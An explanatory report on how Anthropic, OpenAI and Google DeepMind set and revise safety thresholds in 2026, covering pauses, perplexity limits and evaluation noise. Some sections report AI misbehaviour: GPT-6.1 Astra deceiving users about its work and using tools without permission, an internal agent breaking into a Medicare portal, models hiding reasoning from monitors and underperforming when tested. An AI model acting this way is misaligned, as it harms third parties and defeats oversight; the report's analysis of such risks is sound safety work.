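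| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction at least matches theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

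"Highly capable" meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic put that rate at 35-fold growth a year, so two years of progress would be an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

These conditions leave out the most likely case, in which Anthropic and a rival are both close to such a model and the rival has weak safeguards. Neither requirement to delay applies then. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, version 2.2 required it to act as though the model had. Uncertainty has the opposite effect in version 3.0, because the conditions for delay are not met if Anthropic cannot tell how close its competitors are or how well they protect their models. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to decide whether the conditions are met.

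Version 3.0 added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It must report whether it meets them, and it promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch research projects on unusually strong security.

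Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each must cover all of its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether models have crossed the recommended industry thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It may argue that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

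Independent reviewers must examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold. They still consider the reports an improvement, because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

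### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that the company could still pause when the policy didn't require it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even outside the situations in the table. This states an intent but doesn't specify what would trigger such a pause or what would have to be true before work resumed.

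Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which slightly reduces reliance on Anthropic's own judgment. Version 3.3, on 26 May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few hundred world-leading specialists who could otherwise guide such a project.

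Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and redefined the threshold for automated research, which also determines whether a model is "highly capable". Either of two conditions is enough:

- The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress runs at double both the rate otherwise expected and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly, and automation is a plausible cause.

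Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and doubling the rate would make it grow 81-fold (9²).

The second condition requires progress to speed up. If AI tools were doing much of the research but a bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips, kept the pace of progress steady, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might simply continue. This condition matters in practice because both requirements to delay apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and how to measure progress was still unsettled in December 2026, when Kaplan published figures on another proposed measure.

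### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An injection company has no such reason to keep pumping, because shutting its well reduces the hazard there whatever other companies do.

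It gave three further reasons:

1. The thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, so Anthropic's own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
2. The political climate in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety regulation had made little headway at the federal level.
3. One company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards at all. A report by the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

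Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The Pohang developer had a similar incentive, since calling the April 2017 earthquake natural made it easier to continue. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can admit that a risk is high and still proceed, so it has less reason to avoid the admission, but the admission is also less likely to slow development.

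The claim that one more dangerous model adds little risk is stronger for misuse than for the theft of a uniquely capable model or a loss of control over one. Suppose that rivals' models carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. If attackers would use whichever model is available, adding an Anthropic model of similar ability may leave the total close to 10%. But if Anthropic's model carries its own, independent 10% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, so releasing it nearly doubles the risk.

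Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal to other developers and governments that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted action on the coordination problem the company describes. They think a Risk Report that concludes the danger is unacceptable but still justifies a release will not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding comparable transparency, and argue that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should press harder for regulation.

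They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They accept that the coordination problem is real, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to ever pause. If Anthropic would not have kept the promise, they prefer that it say so.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a pause would slow other developers or only remove a relatively careful one from the frontier, which nobody has tested. The argument that a lone pause is harmful also assumes that Anthropic would remain more careful than its rivals after dropping the rule that had most clearly set it apart.

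### The charge of a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April 2026, that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. He also credited the company for announcing the change in advance instead of silently breaking the old policy later.

Some of his evidence is what Anthropic's employees had told outsiders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the commitment in bold on the policy's second page. Hubinger has since said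 that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that every version allowed the board to change the policy, and that from 2024 the exception for competitors made the commitments conditional. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026. He also said the new commitments still carried some weight because outsiders could verify more of them.

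But the exception does not fully cover what Anthropic did. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival had reached or was about to reach a threshold, and then required it to acknowledge the danger and lobby the government. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected this situation to arise, and it did not announce that the exception applied. It followed its amendment procedure, so it did not violate the policy then in force. But it had let people believe that the promise was firmer than the policy's text made it, and Williams and Freund also fault it for not correcting that impression.

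Few of the critics whom Mowshowitz quotes wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, although for other reasons he would like the company to stop building more powerful models. He still thought a company should answer for breaking a promise, even when keeping it would be a mistake. Mowshowitz concluded that outsiders should now read Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever undertook a long and costly pause.

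### Two restrictions in 2026

Anthropic limited access to its strongest models twice in the months after the rewrite, once by choice and once because the government forced it to.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Selected organisations could still use the model through Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

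The policy did not require this restriction, because version 3.0 had no threshold for cyberattacks and so no trigger for withholding the model or criterion for releasing it. Anthropic also kept developing models of this kind. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, a measure that version 2.2 had listed as a quick substitute for full safeguards. Anthropic thus added a new safeguard when it widened access to this class of model, but did not show that the ability was harmless.

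Three days after that launch, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order affected access to those two models but did not halt Anthropic's work in general. A week after the models returned, Anthropic revised its policy but did not add a threshold for cyberattacks.

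This was closer to a regulator's red light than anything in Anthropic's policy, because an outside authority could enforce it. But it is unclear what level of ability or risk triggered it, or what Anthropic had to show before the models could return. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to new models and had said that it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. This leaves developers with little basis for predicting what would stop their next model.

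## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: warning levels and the choice of measure

When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, OpenAI's policy kept a requirement to halt development. Google DeepMind has no such requirement, but it uses a separate threshold as a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Each company judges its models by its own tests. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that all developers could share, and Anthropic replied that the measure would miss much of what a model can do.

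### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. That September, however, it still applied the existing levels to its newest model.

OpenAI's framework covers harm on the same scale as Anthropic's policy. It tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

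| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
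| Self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

For a High model, OpenAI must have strong security during development. Before deployment, it must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. For all three abilities, OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

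High therefore works like an amber light, and Critical like a red light that allows a restart. OpenAI writes the standard it must meet before restarting. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it would still let OpenAI lower its safeguards nearly to the level of a careless rival's.

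### A self-improvement threshold that could trigger late

OpenAI would rate a model Critical for self-improvement on either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

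The lagging indicator would trigger only after much of the acceleration had happened. If "several months" means three and each step takes four weeks, OpenAI's models would improve by about three steps while the company waited to see whether the pace would last. That much progress would have taken 65 weeks in 2024. A slightly smaller acceleration, to four times the 2024 pace, would never trigger the indicator, even though each year would bring four years' worth of progress. OpenAI says it set the threshold because rapid acceleration could make its oversight inadequate, so a late trigger would leave the company relying on that oversight when it was least likely to work.

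The leading indicator is supposed to give earlier warning, and meeting it is enough by itself to reach the threshold. But its definition includes no test for recognising a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI would also have to judge which improvements are as large as the step from o1 to o3, and that judgement could be disputed when stopping would be expensive.

The other two companies set their thresholds at different speeds of progress. Since July 2026, Anthropic's threshold has required the rate of progress to double. Google DeepMind's requires AI to have been used to make progress "substantially" faster than its historical rate, but gives no number. The same acceleration could therefore cross one company's threshold long before another's.

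### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's first stop of 2026 followed an accident that summer, a security incident during a model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It then resumed smaller projects under stricter controls, but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of a model called Astra. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well.

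On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

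OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, four days after the restart, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. The stops had come before this formal decision, after an accident and an unclear test result.

OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain. It never stopped all development, but the framework did not clearly require that, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's internal measures, which included encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring everything it did (including its written reasoning), and requiring an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. In this first case, reaching Critical led to stronger safeguards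 and a delay of weeks.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two areas:

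- **Deception:** it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done.
- **Scope authorization:** it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved its newest AI model and confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* also reported that the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards.

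Both failures concern how the model behaved, but the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, so a developer could have followed the capability levels closely and still missed this problem. Behavior and capability are connected, since a model that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous if it can also break into well-protected computers, but developers can learn little about one by testing the other.

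OpenAI cancelled the release but said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, much as an injection company might abandon one stage of a well and prepare the next. It may have stopped more than the release. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company paused its top models' training and evaluation in September "at a real competitive cost". It is unclear whether this pause was connected to GPT-6.1 Astra, or how it relates to the summer pause that had partly ended on 28 August.

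GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In the weeks between the two decisions, OpenAI changed how it checks models in general. On the day of the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those industries' are.

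On 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two days later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. These changes make a bad release less likely, but they don't show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra did on the two tests its predecessor failed.

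### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

OpenAI warned in August that a model might already have crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind tries to get its warning earlier. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, defines critical capability levels, the minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

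Each critical level has an alert threshold set "marginally earlier". Like the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, the gap between the two has to cover the progress that a model can make between assessments:

gap ≥ rate of progress × time between assessments

Google DeepMind publishes neither the size of its gap nor a fixed interval between assessments, so outsiders can't calculate whether its alert threshold is early enough. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and later versions only if they have improved enough to undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The framework allows the company to test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress makes the gap too small, so the threshold is adaptive.

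When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind must work out how close the model is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with outside experts if needed. It then draws up a response plan. The framework specifies little of what the plan must contain. According to the framework, most plans will centre on two kinds of measure: security to stop anyone stealing or altering the model, and deployment safeguards such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

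Moving the threshold makes sense if the alert was a false alarm, and any early-warning system will sometimes give one. But it also lets the company reset an alarm on its own judgment. An earlier version of the framework, quoted in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, named councils within Google that could review and approve response plans. Version 3.1 refers only to "appropriate" governance bodies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new version an improvement overall but describes its governance section as thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

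Reaching the critical level doesn't automatically stop training either, so it is an amber light, like the alert threshold before it. For misuse, Google DeepMind must have adequate deployment safeguards before an external release, but not before internal use or further development. Development can continue only if security is adequate, but the company may accept a level of security that matches what other companies apply to similar models. It may also count other companies' weak safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk. This resembles OpenAI's clause on competitors, except that Google DeepMind has no duty to announce when it does this.

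### Perplexity as a common limit

All these thresholds depend on tests of particular abilities, which differ between companies and go out of date as models improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data. He proposed that developers track how well models do this, as a more basic way to compare them.

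This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity converts this back to an ordinary number:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

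perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token in position i. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.

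OpenAI has measured loss privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has used internal code that it keeps out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising it. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Loss therefore fell by only about 0.23 during a very large change in ability, so a limit on loss would have to be precise to about 0.01 to be useful.

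Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". This resumption criterion depends on progress in safety, but Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a developer had met it.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea of agreed limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits would change as safeguards improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control.

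### Kaplan's figures and objections

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared because each company measures loss on its own code. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

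The first is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures he used, which set loss beside Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

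A loss limit could even block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's own index. Kaplan picked examples that make his point, so they do not show how often loss is a poor guide to ability. Lorica notes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But a limit also has to work for models whose loss does not reflect their ability, particularly when developers have a reason to build them.

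Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its model's loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model that never uses the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would notice that at once, but smaller distortions could also matter. If a model gave one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion instead of one half, its loss would rise by about 0.02, which is most of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The model would still be as capable in nearly everything it does.

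Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors could catch the worst cases by reading the training code and data, and by retraining a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They are less sure about honest changes that affect perplexity, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens, because it may be unclear whether these count as gaming.

The third objection is that capping pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". A limit on loss would not detect bad behaviour such as GPT-6.1 Astra's two failures, dishonesty and exceeding its instructions. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning caused those failures.

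Kaplan proposed several measures: a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are more directly related to the danger, much as ground shaking is more directly related to damage than magnitude is, but they are also harder to measure. No developer can measure the ability to evade monitoring on a scale as simple as loss.

### Progress that a limit would not stop

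Larsen and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if companies measured perplexity honestly and accurately. A limit on perplexity stops them from training a better model, but not from discovering better ways to train one. If training efficiency triples in a year, a year-long limit leaves each company with an unused threefold gain. When the limit ends, or a company breaks it, models could improve very quickly. In the meantime, somebody could steal or leak the unused methods.

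They call this stored progress an overhang and say that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. They think the overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst does more harm than the delay did good, and a limit that rises gradually might never release the whole overhang at once. They also suspect that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on pretraining would not prevent the dangerous self-improvement that OpenAI's own threshold describes.

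They still favour the proposal, because companies could later extend a working agreement to other kinds of progress. They would also like it to restrict research into better pretraining methods. A different approach is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work would count, and would rather count too much than too little, since companies would have a reason to relabel their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commentator from METR who considers it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

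OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan's objections directly. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki had already named in his essay: comparing companies, connecting loss to tests that can guide decisions, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. He had also suggested using other measurements alongside perplexity, so he and Kaplan may disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. The difficulty of comparing companies looks the easiest to solve, since Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set without much trouble.

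Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point." According to The Rupture Brief, neither his essay nor Altman and Brockman's provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI began admitting such evaluators in November, but without an agreed limit, the evaluators have no common number to check.

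## How late and how unreliable AI warning signals are

A common limit would work only if developers could detect that a model had reached it while there was still time to respond. Four delays make this harder: between a model gaining an ability and being tested for it, between the test and a decision, between the decision and a halt, and between an incident and its disclosure. The tests also have large errors, and training a model on its own warning signs can make those signs disappear.

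### Four delays

A model can have an ability before anyone has a test for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, the working notes it produces before answering. Developers read those notes to catch bad behaviour, so a model that can control them is harder to monitor. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (October 2026) pointed out that nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

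Developers can also take a long time to decide what a test result means. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, its safety review had found that the model might have reached an early-warning threshold for helping people with few resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Google had taken precautions but was still evaluating the risk, according to The Decoder. OpenAI took 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September 2026, to go from "cannot rule out" to deciding that Astra met its Critical threshold. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025 and still had no clear answer nine months later.

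The delay between deciding to stop and stopping is the least documented. Cancelling a release takes effect at once if nobody outside the company has the model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. Stopping work in progress is harder, because the company has to find every training run, agent and saved copy that the decision covers. OpenAI announced its pause in some internal activities on 7 August, but that is only the date the decision became public. No developer appears to have published how long such a stop took.

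The delay from incident to disclosure has a much better record, thanks to almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next:

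| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
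| 19 September | Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days to the email because it starts from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach, which it found only because an incident in July involving Hugging Face had led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It then waited another 29 days, by its own account to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed report. It has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, but the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a test file on the server. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incidents "during internal training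 and evaluation", so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered them.

Any safety margin has to cover these delays as well as the gap between tests. The sixfold buffer that Anthropic first aimed for would have covered about six months of progress. If an outside authority had to wait 83 days for disclosure and then deliberate for 25 days, almost 60% of that buffer would be gone before it acted.

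### How small test sets blur a threshold

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check. Some questioned whether thresholds suit advanced AI at all.

One limit is the number of test tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, timed by how long people need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Until January 2026 its test set contained 170 tasks, of which only 14 would take a person eight hours or more. Suppose a model solves seven of those 14. The standard error of its success rate is

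SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/14) ≈ 0.134

and the usual 95% confidence interval is

0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.134, or about 24% to 76%

The model might fail three-quarters of such tasks or solve three-quarters of them. METR (2026) then enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more. If a model solves half of those 31, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 32% to 68%. Narrowing that to five percentage points either way would take about 384 tasks. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, and the real interval is wider if a model tends to pass or fail similar tasks together.

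An error of this size can make a model appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. If a policy requires action at a 60% success rate and a model's true rate is 70%, the model has a 22% chance of scoring below 60% on 14 tasks. With 31 tasks, the chance is about 10%.

The published intervals are just as wide. On the old test set, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." An eight-hour threshold would fall inside both intervals, so METR could not tell from either result whether the model had crossed it.

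Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR estimates a model's horizon from a smooth curve fitted to its success rates across all task lengths, so results at one length affect the estimate at another. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved nearly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. METR still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because the model had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. In a March review of its methods, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The same curves could double their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds four times in five.

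### Errors that more tasks would not fix

Noise from a small test set can push an estimate up or down, and more tasks reduce it. Weak elicitation nearly always pushes it down, however many tasks the testers use. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will record 10%. A user who makes ten independent attempts, and can recognise a correct answer, will succeed with probability

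1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Users can run a model with different prompts, tools and computing time from those the testers used, and these can change how well it performs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores often depend heavily on such details and that test conditions often differ from those in real products. A high score proves that the model can do the task, so it is stronger evidence than a low score, which may only mean that the testers didn't find out how to get the model to do it.

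Saturation is a different problem. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that further progress hardly changes the score. Ho and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, model a score as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the score responds to the difference between them. With α at 1, a model whose capability rises from D to D + 1 improves its score from 50% to 73%. A rise from D + 3 to D + 4 improves the score only from 95% to 98%. Mistakes in the answer key can hide even this small gain, since they cap the score below 100%.

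The curve is just as flat at the bottom. On a very hard benchmark, models can improve a lot while still scoring close to zero, so the test may give no warning until shortly before models begin to pass it. A useful test has to be neither too easy nor too hard for current models, and when progress is fast, it soon stops being useful. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which is why its interval reached 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

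A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves more cautiously or performs below its ability, the result does not show what it would do in real use. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the model can recognise those too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

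### How acting on a signal can spoil it

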